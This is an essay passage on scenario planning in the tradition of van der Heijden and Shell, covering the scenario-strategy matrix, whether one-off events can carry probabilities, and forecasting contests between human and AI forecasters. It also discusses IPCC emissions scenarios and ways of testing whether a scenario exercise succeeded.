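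A management team works together to draw the diagram, repeatedly asking why a customer would choose their company. Bradfield describes an Indian company, the world's largest maker of files, that did this as Chinese tools were improving. It had always invested in products and factories and left marketing to its distributors, because it believed everyone knew its name. After testing the diagram against scenarios, the managers concluded that they needed to spend on marketing too. That was sensible, but a competent marketing consultant might have reached the same conclusion without scenarios.

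### A wind tunnel for South Africa

The planners can now bring the two models together through *wind tunnelling*. Aircraft designers test a model aircraft in a wind tunnel under different conditions, change the design and test it again. Here, the strategy is the aircraft and the scenarios are the conditions. The managers work through every strategy in every scenario and record the results in a grid called the scenario-strategy matrix.

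Van der Heijden's example is a multinational company under heavy pressure to leave South Africa in the early 1990s. It saw four options: withdraw, continue as it was, make only short-term investments, or invest for the long term. He sets these against four scenarios that 22 South African politicians, activists, academics and businesspeople wrote in 1991 and 1992 at Mont Fleur, a conference center outside Cape Town. Reos Partners' *Mont Fleur Scenarios* (2005) summarizes them. In "Ostrich" the white government fails to reach a settlement with its opponents and stays in power. In "Lame Duck" there is a settlement, but the transition is slow and indecisive. In "Icarus" a new government takes over quickly and spends more than the country can afford. In "Flight of the Flamingos" the new government's policies are sustainable, and the whole population shares in the growth.

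Van der Heijden left the cells of his matrix empty, so the figures below are invented to show how the method works. They give the company's gain or loss over ten years, in millions of dollars, compared with withdrawing immediately.

| Strategy | Ostrich | Lame Duck | Icarus | Flamingos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue as is | −10 | 5 | −5 | 20 |
| Short-term investments | −15 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
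| Long-term investments | −60 | −20 | −50 | 100 |

Short-term investments do fairly well in Icarus because they pay off during the spending boom, before the crash. A new factory would not yet have earned back its cost when the crash came.

Van der Heijden tells managers to read the matrix one strategy at a time, because the spread of results along a strategy's row shows how risky it is. Results for long-term investment range from a loss of 60 to a gain of 100, while those for short-term investment range only from a loss of 15 to a gain of 30.

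He also tells them not to choose a "most likely" scenario. Doing so would make them ignore most of the uncertainty before they decide. Suppose they give Flamingos a 40% chance and each of the other three scenarios 20%. If they plan only for Flamingos, they will look only at the last column and build the factory. But there is a 60% chance that one of the other scenarios happens, and the factory loses money in all three.

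The next step is to improve the strategies. For example, the company could build the factory in stages and commit to the second stage only after a settlement and the new government's first budgets. Suppose this would lose 20 in Ostrich, gain 5 in Lame Duck, break even in Icarus and gain 75 in Flamingos. The company would give up a quarter of the best outcome and avoid most of the worst ones.

Someone who favors probabilities could accept all of this and still want to weight the columns. With the chances above, the average results would be:

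Long-term: (0.4 × 100) + 0.2 × (−60 − 20 − 50) = 14

Short-term: (0.4 × 30) + 0.2 × (−15 + 10 + 10) = 13

Staged: (0.4 × 75) + 0.2 × (−20 + 5 + 0) = 27

Van der Heijden would refuse to do this calculation, but it shows what the redesign achieves. If the three scenarios other than Flamingos are equally likely, long-term investment has the best average result of the original four strategies when the chance of Flamingos is above about 39%, and short-term investment does when it is below that. The managers would have to argue over whether the chance was 35% or 45%. If they add the staged factory, it has the best average whenever the chance is between about 13% and 61%, so they need only a very rough estimate.

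The managers also judge likelihood when they choose the columns. Van der Heijden says that few organizations would plan for a worldwide nuclear war, which is possible but not a practical planning assumption. Leaving it out may be reasonable for a company deciding on a factory, but it means that whoever picks the scenarios has already given some futures a weight of zero.

Van der Heijden wants managers to judge each strategy on its financial results, its risk, and how well it fits the company's existing strengths and culture. A formal decision analyst would weight these criteria and add up a score, but in his experience most management teams avoid this and keep adjusting the strategies until the choice becomes clear. He says managers should consider a strategy that does very well in some scenarios and badly in others only if the organization would survive the worst case.

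### Meetings, corridors and a rule about proposals

The staged factory also shows why van der Heijden thinks of strategy as what he calls a learning loop. The company builds the first stage, sees how the government behaves, revises its picture of the country and decides about the second stage. That decision gives it new experience to think about. The loop depends on people telling each other what they have seen.

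Managers control an organization's formal strategic conversation, such as budget meetings and strategy reviews, but it often has little effect on what people believe. Informal conversations over lunch or on the golf course have a strong effect, but managers can hardly control them. A company that cancels useless meetings therefore leaves more of its strategy to informal conversations. Lang (2021), in *Kees van der Heijden, a personal reflection*, connects this view to van der Heijden's training as an engineer. She thinks he saw conversation as infrastructure that an organization needs to survive, much as a city needs its roads.

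Van der Heijden believed that if managers leave an organization's conversation alone, it tends to go wrong through either groupthink or fragmentation. In groupthink, colleagues who already think alike make similar plans, have similar experiences and come to think even more alike, until nobody listens to an unusual idea. Fragmentation happens when colleagues share too little. Each department acts on its own view and learns only from its own experience, so the views drift further apart.

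A scenario exercise is supposed to counter both. In the first phase, the group collects as many views as it can, including outsiders' views, and nobody may dismiss any of them. In the second phase, it fits the views into a few stories. Two managers who disagree about the government's intentions no longer have to argue until one wins, because each can see his theory in one of the scenarios. This probably improves the discussion, but it does not settle which manager is right, and some decisions depend on that.

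To get scenarios into everyday talk, van der Heijden recommends short, vivid names and plausible stories that bear on the organization's own business. Shell also required anyone who put a new proposal to top management to evaluate its economics against the current set of scenarios, so a manager who wanted money for a project had to get out the scenario book and think about how the project would do in each scenario. According to van der Heijden, this made the scenarios part of daily discussion. *Integrating scenarios into strategic planning at Royal Dutch/Shell* (Schoemaker and van der Heijden, 1992) also describes new methods that Shell developed to make scenarios mean more to line managers, who run the operating businesses.

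### Planning as learning

De Geus had the same aim and based his argument on a theory of decisions. According to *Arie de Geus*, a biography on his website, senior managers at Shell thought that making a decision meant applying what they already knew, while he thought it meant learning. A management team has to notice a signal, fit it into its picture of the world, draw a conclusion and act on it, and he pointed out that psychologists describe learning in much the same steps. He published the argument in a 1988 *Harvard Business Review* article, "Planning as Learning". On this view, planners should help managers learn rather than hand them a document about the next five or ten years.

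His best example is the oil price in 1985. Oil companies' boards worried all year that it might fall, and between December and the following April it dropped from $30 a barrel to $10. The energy consultant Daniel Yergin told de Geus that the boards had discussed at length whether the price would fall. Yergin knew of no company that had discussed what it would do if that happened. De Geus said that a board can argue for hours about whether the price will fall without reaching a conclusion, but asking what the company would do leads the board to start making a plan.

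De Geus also thought that everyone who had to act on a decision should go through the reasoning, because explaining it to them afterward doesn't work well. Left to themselves, companies took about 18 months to respond to a signal with a major change, and sometimes five years or more. He reported that Shell acted three times as fast when managers first tried out their options on a computer model of the business, separately from the actual decision. He did not say in the lecture how Shell measured this or how many decisions the figure covered.

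The record of van der Heijden's consulting unit at Shell is less encouraging. In four years it worked with about 40 operating companies and business units. Demand was so high that top management worried that local managers were calling in the consultants whenever they faced a hard decision. Clients valued the work, and many considered it a success. But when Shell checked on some of them two or three years later, it found "not a trace left" of the more systematic methods the consultants had taught, according to *Strategy Reviews as Learning*.

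This is unusually frank evidence from people who believed in the approach, and it counts against van der Heijden's larger claim. The consultants apparently helped teams with their immediate problems, but he wanted to improve the continuing conversation, and that effect seems to have faded after the consultants left. Shell's rule about proposals may have done more, because it applied to every request for money and didn't depend on anyone remembering a workshop.

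Rowland and Spaniol (2022), in *Robust action and scenarios*, report other criticisms. Robert Fildes, a forecasting scholar, thinks problems of research design have to be resolved before anyone can say how best to build and use scenarios. Gerard Hodgkinson, who has run scenario workshops, thinks van der Heijden paid too little attention to emotion. A new way of seeing the business can threaten a powerful manager's sense of who he is, and the discussion can quickly turn ugly. Bradfield describes a case where trouble arose earlier, in the interviews for a scenario project. A chief executive in Singapore wanted the project to unite his senior managers, but several of them complained about how he ran the company. Bradfield advised him to sort that out first, and he agreed.

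### Scenarios for people who did not write them

Van der Heijden says scenarios that are extremely helpful to the group that made them usually mean little to anyone else. Someone else's scenarios would suit an organization "only by pure coincidence". Planners should therefore make scenarios with the people who will use them. Rowland and Spaniol consider this shift away from making scenarios *for* a client an important part of his influence.

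He calls the claim well documented but does not name a study. His theory offers one explanation, that different groups are puzzled by different things. Another is that people tend to like what they have worked hard on. If the second explanation is right, the makers' enthusiasm is little evidence of the scenarios' quality, and the outsiders' indifference may be the fairer judgment.

The claim that scenarios rarely matter to people who did not help make them is also hard to reconcile with Shell's rule about proposals, because most of the managers who had to consult the scenario book had not written it. If the claim were right, the rule would have led managers to do a lot of paperwork without much thought.

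Mont Fleur is a better test, because the team tried hard to reach other people. They published a 14-page newspaper insert, made a 30-minute video and presented the scenarios to more than fifty groups, including political parties, companies and trade unions. Reos Partners reports that F.W. de Klerk, the leader of the governing National Party, said "I am not an Ostrich," and that at least one party reconsidered its approach to the constitutional negotiations. De Klerk's remark shows that he knew of the Ostrich scenario and didn't want to be associated with it, but not that he changed his mind. Reos Partners has an interest in the story, because it is a consulting firm that runs such projects.

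An earlier South African case offers similar evidence. The mining company Anglo American published its "High Road" and "Low Road" scenarios in 1986, and its planner Clem Sunter gave hundreds of presentations on them. In *Beyond the State*, Ilbury argues that the scenarios contributed significantly to a shift in public debate from apartheid toward democracy. His main evidence is interviews with Sunter and with Roelf Meyer, a National Party negotiator. Ilbury has written a book with Sunter, and he acknowledges that tracing cause and effect would be nearly impossible.

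If these scenarios did matter to outsiders, van der Heijden's theory can explain why. Almost everyone in South Africa was wondering what would come after apartheid, so the authors and their audience had the same question. A shipping company that reads an oil company's scenarios doesn't share the oil company's questions in this way. So his claim seems too strong as stated. A scenario needs to take up something its users already half understand, and making it with them is the most reliable way to find out what that is.

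Recent practice supports the weaker version. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe a 2025 project at Unum, a British insurer. The strategy team identified the executives' assumptions about the future from a survey and interviews, and staff and outside experts then built scenarios to challenge two of them. A language model drafted the narratives. The executives, who had not written the scenarios, first saw the finished set in March, partly as three-minute videos, and by this account discussed it productively. However, two of the article's four authors work for the companies it describes. The other company, the Finnish food producer Fazer, learned that people easily put scenarios aside unless these are part of an existing strategy process.

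Published scenarios usually lack both the interviews and the process. EU-LISTCO's *Scenarios for Governance Breakdown and Violent Conflict in the EU's Neighbourhood* (2019), a booklet of 13 scenarios from a research project, accepts that a scenario's usefulness "lies in the eyes of its creators", but expresses the hope that readers will learn something too. Participants can help others learn from the scenarios. Mische, who has assembled data on more than 230 public scenario projects, describes in *Talk, Ties, and Social Times* (2025) how participants retell the stories in their own organizations.

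A reader with no such contact can still use a published scenario to test a strategy, but the scenario supplies at most one column of a matrix of strategies against scenarios. The reader must add the organization's own strategies, judge how each would fare, and check whether the scenario bears on anything the organization is unsure about. Few readers are likely to do all this on their own, so authors who want to influence decisions should work through these steps with the decision-makers.

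## The opposing case: even unique events can be given probabilities and scored

Van der Heijden refused to weight scenarios because he thought the weights would mean nothing. He writes that a manager who wants one best answer to a strategic question can deal with uncertainty in three ways. The manager can ask the best experts for the most likely future and plan for that. The manager can also put a margin of error on each variable and carry it through the calculation. The third way is to describe several futures, give each a probability and average the results, as in the sums for the South African factory, which requires a source for the probabilities.

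Van der Heijden accepts probabilities that come from a long record of similar events, such as past weather, or from the laws of nature, as with dice. Strategic questions tend to be unique, so they offer neither. An expert who has to give a number anyway will rely on an analogy. One manager expects everyone to use the Internet because everyone took to the telephone. Another thinks Europe will very probably adopt a common currency because it created a common market. Since nobody can assess how well the telephone predicts the Internet, van der Heijden concludes that such probabilities are "untestable, arbitrary, and meaningless". He accepts the mathematics of decision theory but objects to putting these numbers into it.

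The American economist Frank Knight made a similar distinction in his 1921 book *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* between *risk*, where people can know the odds, and *uncertainty*, where they can't. A fire insurer faces risk, because it has records for thousands of houses and can charge each owner for the average loss. The founder of a new kind of business faces uncertainty, because there is no group of similar businesses to average over. Knight thought profit was the reward for bearing uncertainty, and van der Heijden likewise describes it as what entrepreneurs earn by taking on the unknowable.

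Both of van der Heijden's examples came true. Europe launched the euro in 1999, and the Internet spread about as widely as the telephone had. Two successes are weak evidence about the managers' judgment, especially as nobody counted the failures of similar reasoning. But they show that people can test a prediction about a unique event if someone writes it down with a date.

People can test analogies too. The telephone is only one case, but a researcher could list fifty new communication technologies and count how many became universal. Making the list would take some judgment about what counts as similar, but so does forecasting the weather, since no two days are identical and the forecaster has to decide which past days resemble tomorrow. Some events have fewer similar cases than others, but most have at least one.

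### A ticket that pays $100

The English philosopher Frank Ramsey, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage developed a theory of probability that does not need a class of similar events. On their view, a probability is a person's degree of belief, which shows in their choices. Ramsey remarked that whenever people go to the station they are betting that a train will run, and that they would stay at home if they doubted it enough.

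Suppose a manager in 1972 can buy a ticket that pays $100 if Saudi Arabia cuts its oil production within two years. If he would pay at most $30 for it, his degree of belief is 30%, a number that has a clear meaning even though the event is unique.

It is not entirely arbitrary either, because his beliefs have to be consistent with one another. If he would also pay $80 for a ticket that pays $100 when Saudi Arabia does *not* cut production, someone can sell him both tickets for $110. Exactly one will pay, so he loses $10 whatever the Saudis do. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that a person can avoid sure losses of this kind only if his degrees of belief obey the ordinary rules of probability. Savage started from choices in general and proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if he had assigned probabilities to events and values to outcomes, then picked the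 option with the highest average value.

A manager who declines to give a probability still has to decide whether to build the factory. In the South African example, a manager who prefers long-term to short-term investment because its average result is better has in effect assumed that the chance of Flamingos is above about 39%. If he never states that number, his colleagues can't ask him why he believes it.

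But people do not always choose as Savage's theory requires. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. Most people prefer to draw from the urn with the known mixture, whether the prize is for drawing a red ball or a black one. No single set of probabilities explains both choices, because red and black would each need to have less than a 50% chance in the second urn. So people do care about Knight's distinction. Defenders of the theory usually call this a mistake, but a decision-maker may reasonably want to know whether an expert's "50%" is based on good evidence or on none.

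### Scoring a forecaster on unlike events

A person's beliefs can be perfectly consistent and still be nearly all wrong. Testing them requires comparing them with many events, but the events don't have to resemble each other. A forecaster can give one probability for an election in Brazil, another for the price of copper and a third for a merger. After a few hundred forecasts, that forecaster's judgments form a class with a known record, although van der Heijden found no such class among the events themselves.

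The usual measure is the *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average, over all the forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and lower is better.

Suppose that seven out of ten events happen. Three forecasters who each give the same probability every time would score as follows:

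Always 70%: (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.21

Always 50%: (7 × 0.5² + 3 × 0.5²) ÷ 10 = 0.25

Always 95%: (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.27

The forecaster who always said 95% was right that most of the events would happen, but scored worse than the one who always said 50%, because three confident mistakes hurt the score more than seven confident successes helped it.

In this example, the score for always saying *p* is 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)², which is lowest when *p* is 70%. By the same algebra, a forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance gets the best expected score by saying 70%, rather than exaggerating or hedging.

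Calibration is only part of the score. A forecaster who gave 90% to each of the seven events that happened and 20% to each of the three that didn't would score about 0.02. She would be slightly underconfident, but far more useful than the perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 70% every time, because she could tell which events were more likely.

Ten events are too few to show any of this reliably. If each had been a coin toss, seven or more would still have happened about 17% of the time. Questions also differ in difficulty. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), the economist and columnist Tim Harford points out that it is easy to say whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month, but much harder to say whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. A fair contest therefore needs many questions, and the competitors should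 answer the same ones.

### From dart-throwing chimps to bots

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began running contests of this kind in the 1980s, after he noticed that highly regarded experts disagreed fundamentally about the Cold War. He collected their predictions about politics and economics and waited to see what happened. According to Harford's summary of Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts did barely better than dart-throwing chimpanzees.

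This early result partly supports van der Heijden, who had told managers not to trust experts' probabilities. But Tetlock could get it only because the probabilities were testable. He went on to find people who were consistently good at forecasting, whom he called "superforecasters" in a 2015 book with Dan Gardner. If all probabilities for one-off events were arbitrary, nobody should have been able to keep forecasting better than others for long.

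The newest contests compare skilled people with AI systems. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a tournament in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots give probabilities for the same questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains the scoring. When an event happens, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the professionals'. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

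*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score for each season. The right-hand column converts each score into the probability that the bots would have given to an event that happened, if the professionals had given it 80%.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability, if the professionals gave 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
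| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

The summer gap between the teams is far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). The best individuals were still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

ForecastBench is a rival test from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. On its index, a forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. Harford reports scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialized AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models with no special tuning. He notes that even the best are closer to chance than to perfection. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a probability of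 68.9% to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't, which is a Brier score of about 0.10.

The AI systems caught up quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives Brier scores from October 2025 of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, was slightly ahead of them on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Those questions matter most for van der Heijden's argument because many are about novel, one-off events, so a forecaster can't simply look up how often something similar has happened. Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote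 in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that they are now close.

One weakness of the ForecastBench comparison is that the superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions, the superforecasters in 2024 and the AI systems later. The institute therefore has to adjust for difficulty, and it says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, adds that forecasters see the current market price for each market question. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore do well by copying the price with small changes.

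This is a good reason to doubt the rankings, but a weaker reason to doubt that one-off events can have useful probabilities. A market price is a probability that people have put on such an event with money at stake. If hundreds of forecasters can't beat it, the price must contain a good deal of information.

### What the tournaments leave out

Most of these questions are about the next few months. The Metaculus questions for spring 2026 all concerned events between January and May, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Shell needed to know about the fifteen years in which a refinery would pay off its cost. Tournament organizers also need questions with answers that nobody will dispute. They can ask whether gasoline will average more than $4 a gallon in April, but not whether governments will come to see oil companies as a problem, which a Shell executive might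 have cared about more. One can break a vague question into several precise ones, but someone has to think of them.

Short questions also favor continuity. Metaculus instructs its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring resolved as "no". That is sensible advice for the tournament, but Wack's complaint was that forecasts fail at the major shifts, and an average score can hide such a failure. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance to one event that happens, and is perfect on 99 other questions, has a Brier score of 0.009. If that one event ruins the company, the excellent score is no comfort. (In the same instructions, Metaculus tells the bots to describe a scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes" before they settle on a number, so the bots write very small scenarios themselves.)

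Forecasts of rare catastrophes are even harder to score. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred independent disasters and another gives each of them 0.1%. The chance that none of the disasters happens is about 37% if the first forecaster is right and about 90% if the second is. So even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten, a hundred forecasts with no disaster would favor the lower estimate without proving it right. For nuclear war, we don't have a hundred independent cases to count. A forecaster could still earn trust on ordinary questions, but whether that skill carries over to extreme ones is mostly a guess.

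Strategic questions are often conditional as well. A board wants to know what will happen to the company *if* it builds the refinery. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind the best human forecasters.

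Even with a correct conditional forecast, the board may not know what effect its decision would have. Alexander asks whether a Democratic victory would harm the economy. If a bad economy led voters to choose the Democrats and then persisted, the forecast "if they win, the economy will probably be bad" would be correct even though their victory did no harm. Similarly, companies may build refineries mostly when demand is strong, so refineries and profits would go together even if an extra refinery added nothing to profits. Because nobody can rerun the world with a different decision, the institute is studying the problem in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

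Forecasters also have a poor record in at least one field, the progress of AI. In the summer of 2026, Alexander reports, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open problems in mathematics, that year. AI solved one by November. A single miss would mean little, because one in twenty of a good forecaster's 5% events should happen. But according to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and well-calibrated forecasters should not keep missing in the same direction. A good record on elections and gasoline prices evidently doesn't guarantee good judgment about a field changing this fast.

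Even a very accurate forecast can be produced without the discussion that van der Heijden cared about. Harford compares asking a machine for a forecast to asking it for an essay. The result may be excellent, but the person who asked for it has missed the thinking. He values scenario exercises because they make experts and decision-makers think about the future together. People who make their own forecasts may benefit in a similar way. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarized.

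### Forty scenarios without a probability

Climate researchers had their own version of this dispute, over scenarios that thousands of strangers would use. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. It contained 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions up to 2100, in four families called A1, A2, B1 and B2. The A1 family had three groups, which differed in how far the world relied on fossil fuels. None of the 40 scenarios included new climate policies.

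The authors gave none of the scenarios a probability and wrote that none was the most likely or the "best guess". They called each family and group "equally sound" and recommended that most analyses use more than one family. Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, argued in a 2001 letter to *Nature*, *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than try to guess which was most likely.

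Nakicenovic gave fuller reasons in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004), an essay he wrote with Robert Lempert of RAND and two other colleagues. They were willing to estimate probabilities for some physical quantities, such as how much the planet warms for a given rise in carbon dioxide, because a century and a half of temperature records constrains them. But emissions depend on population, economic growth and technology, which influence each other and change in character over time. The 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th, so a distribution based on past trends could mislead policymakers.

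The American climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that people would use probabilities anyway. According to the IPCC's later summary (2007), he and others warned that users without guidance would pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all were equally likely. If experts did not estimate the probabilities, decision-makers would do so themselves, without experts' techniques for controlling well-known biases.

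Treating the scenarios as equally likely is ambiguous, because the probabilities depend on how the scenarios are grouped. A user who weights the four families equally gives A1 a 25% chance, while one who weights the six groups equally gives it 50%, because three of the groups belong to A1. The authors divided the scenarios that way to cover the range of uncertainty and never meant the number of groups to indicate likelihood.

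Schneider's side could point to actual estimates. The IPCC's 2001 assessment had used the scenarios to project warming of between 1.4°C and 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100, with no indication of how likely the extremes were. Reilly and colleagues estimated a 90% range of 1.1–4.5°C. Wigley and Raper, using different methods, put it at 1.7–4.9°C. The two groups disagreed by about half a degree at each end, but both thought the top of the published range was very unlikely. Policymakers could have used that information, although nobody can fully check either estimate until 2100.

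The IPCC's authors replied that, for good scientific reasons, nobody could determine objective probabilities for such events. The 2001 assessment's lead authors had agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was well enough accepted and documented to pass the panel's review. This is partly an argument about what a large committee can publish, which is a separate matter from whether a probability means anything. Elsewhere in the same assessment, the IPCC defined the probability of an event as the degree of belief among its authors and reviewers, which is very close to how Ramsey and de Finetti understood probability.

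Lempert and colleagues' better reply was to change the order of the work. Analysts usually estimate probabilities first and then look for the policy with the best average result. They recommend starting with a policy instead. A computer tests it against thousands of scenarios and picks out those in which the policy does badly. The analysts look for cheap changes that would protect it, and only then ask how likely the remaining bad scenarios would have to be for another policy to be better. Lempert and Schlesinger had done this for one climate policy. Whether to keep it depended mainly on the chances of drastic climate damage and of a highly variable climate, so a policymaker could ignore most of the other uncertainties.

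They recommended this for what they called *deep uncertainty*, where the people involved don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the results. They argued that under those conditions politicians will tend to believe whichever expert's probabilities suit their existing views. Smith and Stern (2011) likewise held that governments can act rationally on climate change without precise probabilities, by treating it as a risk management problem.

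The method resembles van der Heijden's wind tunnel, but it is computerized and brings in probabilities at the end. The staged factory in South Africa shows the benefit, because managers who disagreed widely about the chance of Flamingos could still agree to build it. Lempert and colleagues admit that their approach is in many respects *more* subjective than the usual one, since someone has to choose the models and the policies to test. It also helps less when there are few ways to hedge. If the only options are to build or not to build, and the experts' estimates fall on both sides of the probability at which the better choice changes, somebody still has to judge how likely the bad outcome is.

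### Whose business as usual?

Schneider's prediction about users came true, including in his own writing. In his 2009 *Nature* essay *The worst-case scenario*, he called A1FI, the A1 group that relies most heavily on fossil fuels, "business as usual". The phrase can simply mean that governments adopt no new climate policies, but many readers will take it to mean the future to expect.

A larger dispute concerned RCP8.5, the highest of four pathways that climate modelers adopted around 2011. The number is the extra energy, in watts per square meter, that greenhouse gases and other human influences would trap by 2100. Its developers did not give it a probability either, but many researchers used it as the business-as-usual case when estimating the damage from climate change. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* that it had become increasingly implausible because it assumed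 a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. They wanted modelers to present it as an unlikely worst case. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied the same year that total emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%, and that it was still the best guide to the period up to 2050.

The two sides were partly talking about different dates, and a pathway can fit well until 2050 and badly by 2100. Giving separate probabilities for each date could have shown them how much they really disagreed. Van der Heijden can tell a dozen managers in a workshop not to choose a most likely scenario, and correct them if they do, but people who publish a scenario can't do that for readers they will never meet. For them, giving a rough range of probabilities, with the reasons for it, is probably safer than leaving readers to supply their own.

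## What counts as success when the aim is a changed mind

Wack and van der Heijden wanted people to judge scenarios by their effect on the managers who use them, but there are several effects to look for. A planner who says an exercise "worked" could mean that managers changed their beliefs, that their new beliefs fit the evidence better, that they made a different decision, or that the company ended up better off than it would have been otherwise. An exercise can achieve some of these without the others.

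### Four tests for a tanker order

Take the Shell manager who sat through the planners' presentation in 1972 and then went back to ordering tankers. Someone could have tested its effect on him like this:

| Test | What to measure | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Changed beliefs | His estimate of future growth in oil demand, before the presentation and three months after it | He gives about the same estimate both times |
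| Better beliefs | How far each estimate is from one by independent analysts, and later from actual growth | The new estimate is no closer than the old one |
| Changed decision | The tankers he orders, compared with the plan he filed before the presentation | He orders what he had planned to order |
| Better results | Shell's profit from shipping, compared with that of similar companies that did not use scenarios | Shell does no better than they do |

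The planner should fill in the right-hand column before the exercise begins. Otherwise he can measure everything, pick the one figure that changed, and claim that changing it was his aim.

A manager's estimate of demand is a crude measure of their mental model. Wack mostly wanted managers to think about things they had been leaving out, such as what the Saudi government would do with its money. A researcher could ask managers to list what might ruin their plans, before and after they work through the scenarios, and count how many mention the governments of oil-producing countries each time.

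Decisions are easier to observe than changed minds, because companies keep records of what they buy. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* gives the example of the delivery company UPS, whose managers considered four scenarios. One of them, "Brave New World", described a deregulated, globalized market and, according to the article, convinced them to invest in retail locations. The article calls such examples anecdotal. Showing that the scenario made the difference would require a record of what the managers were inclined to do beforehand, because if they already wanted the retail locations, the scenario may only have given them a good argument for the investment.

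An unchanged decision isn't always a failure, either. If the tankers would pay for themselves in every scenario, the manager should order them. A fairer test would be to choose several decisions that everyone agrees are still open, and to count the exercise as a failure if none of them changes.

### A changed mind can be further from the truth

Suppose the manager first gives an oil shortage within three years a 20% chance, then hears a gripping scenario about one and raises his estimate to 70%. If the evidence supports 40%, he was 20 points too low and is now 30 points too high. His expected Brier score is 0.24 + (*p* − 0.4)², where *p* is his estimate, so it worsens from 0.28 to 0.33. If success were measured only by whether he reported on a questionnaire that the presentation had changed his thinking, this would count as a success.

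Changed beliefs are not enough to count as success, because a short, evocative name and a good presenter help a story spread whether or not it is true. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned experts to different scenarios, and the experts' opinions of an investment shifted according to how it fared in their scenario. If two groups start with the same belief and move in opposite directions, at least one is moving away from the truth.

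A planner could test whether a scenario's analysis or its storytelling changes managers' minds. Half the managers would get a scenario based on careful analysis, and the other half would get an equally vivid one with a serious error in it (and learn of the error afterward). If both halves changed their minds by the same amount, the storytelling was probably the main reason.

Managers hold many small beliefs about the future that someone can check at once. Defenders of scenarios can object that nobody knows in advance what to believe about a unique future, and this is often true of the final probability. But a Shell manager who expected oil to stay plentiful in 1972 could have checked that belief, without knowing what would happen in 1973, by asking the company's exploration staff whether they expected to find enough.

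### An exercise that cannot fail

If planners can choose the test of success afterward, they can defend their method whatever happens. They can point to a scenario that came true or, if none did, say that scenarios are not forecasts. If managers ignore the scenarios, planners can say that the exercise may still influence their thinking later. If managers act on the scenarios and lose money, planners can blame the uncertainty of the future.

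Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005) write in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* that Shell's record of anticipating major changes made scenarios much more credible inside the company. They then call the accuracy of the scenarios "only of secondary importance". But by the same reasoning, inaccurate scenarios should have reduced that credibility.

A planner who says his job is to change minds has failed if nobody listens, however accurate his scenario was, whereas a forecaster whose client ignores a correct warning can reasonably say that he did his job.

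Some practitioners accept this. Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's decision centers had acted, considered that a failure, and changed his method. He compared his work to scouting for a wolf pack, and said that a scout whose pack does not notice something serious should ask himself, "are you in front?" Kleiner, in strategy+business, describes his own failure during the dot-com boom. He helped an Internet service provider write three scenarios of easy success and a fourth, "Gruel", in which investors stopped funding Internet companies. He could not get his clients to take Gruel seriously. They built no cash reserves, and the company no longer exists.

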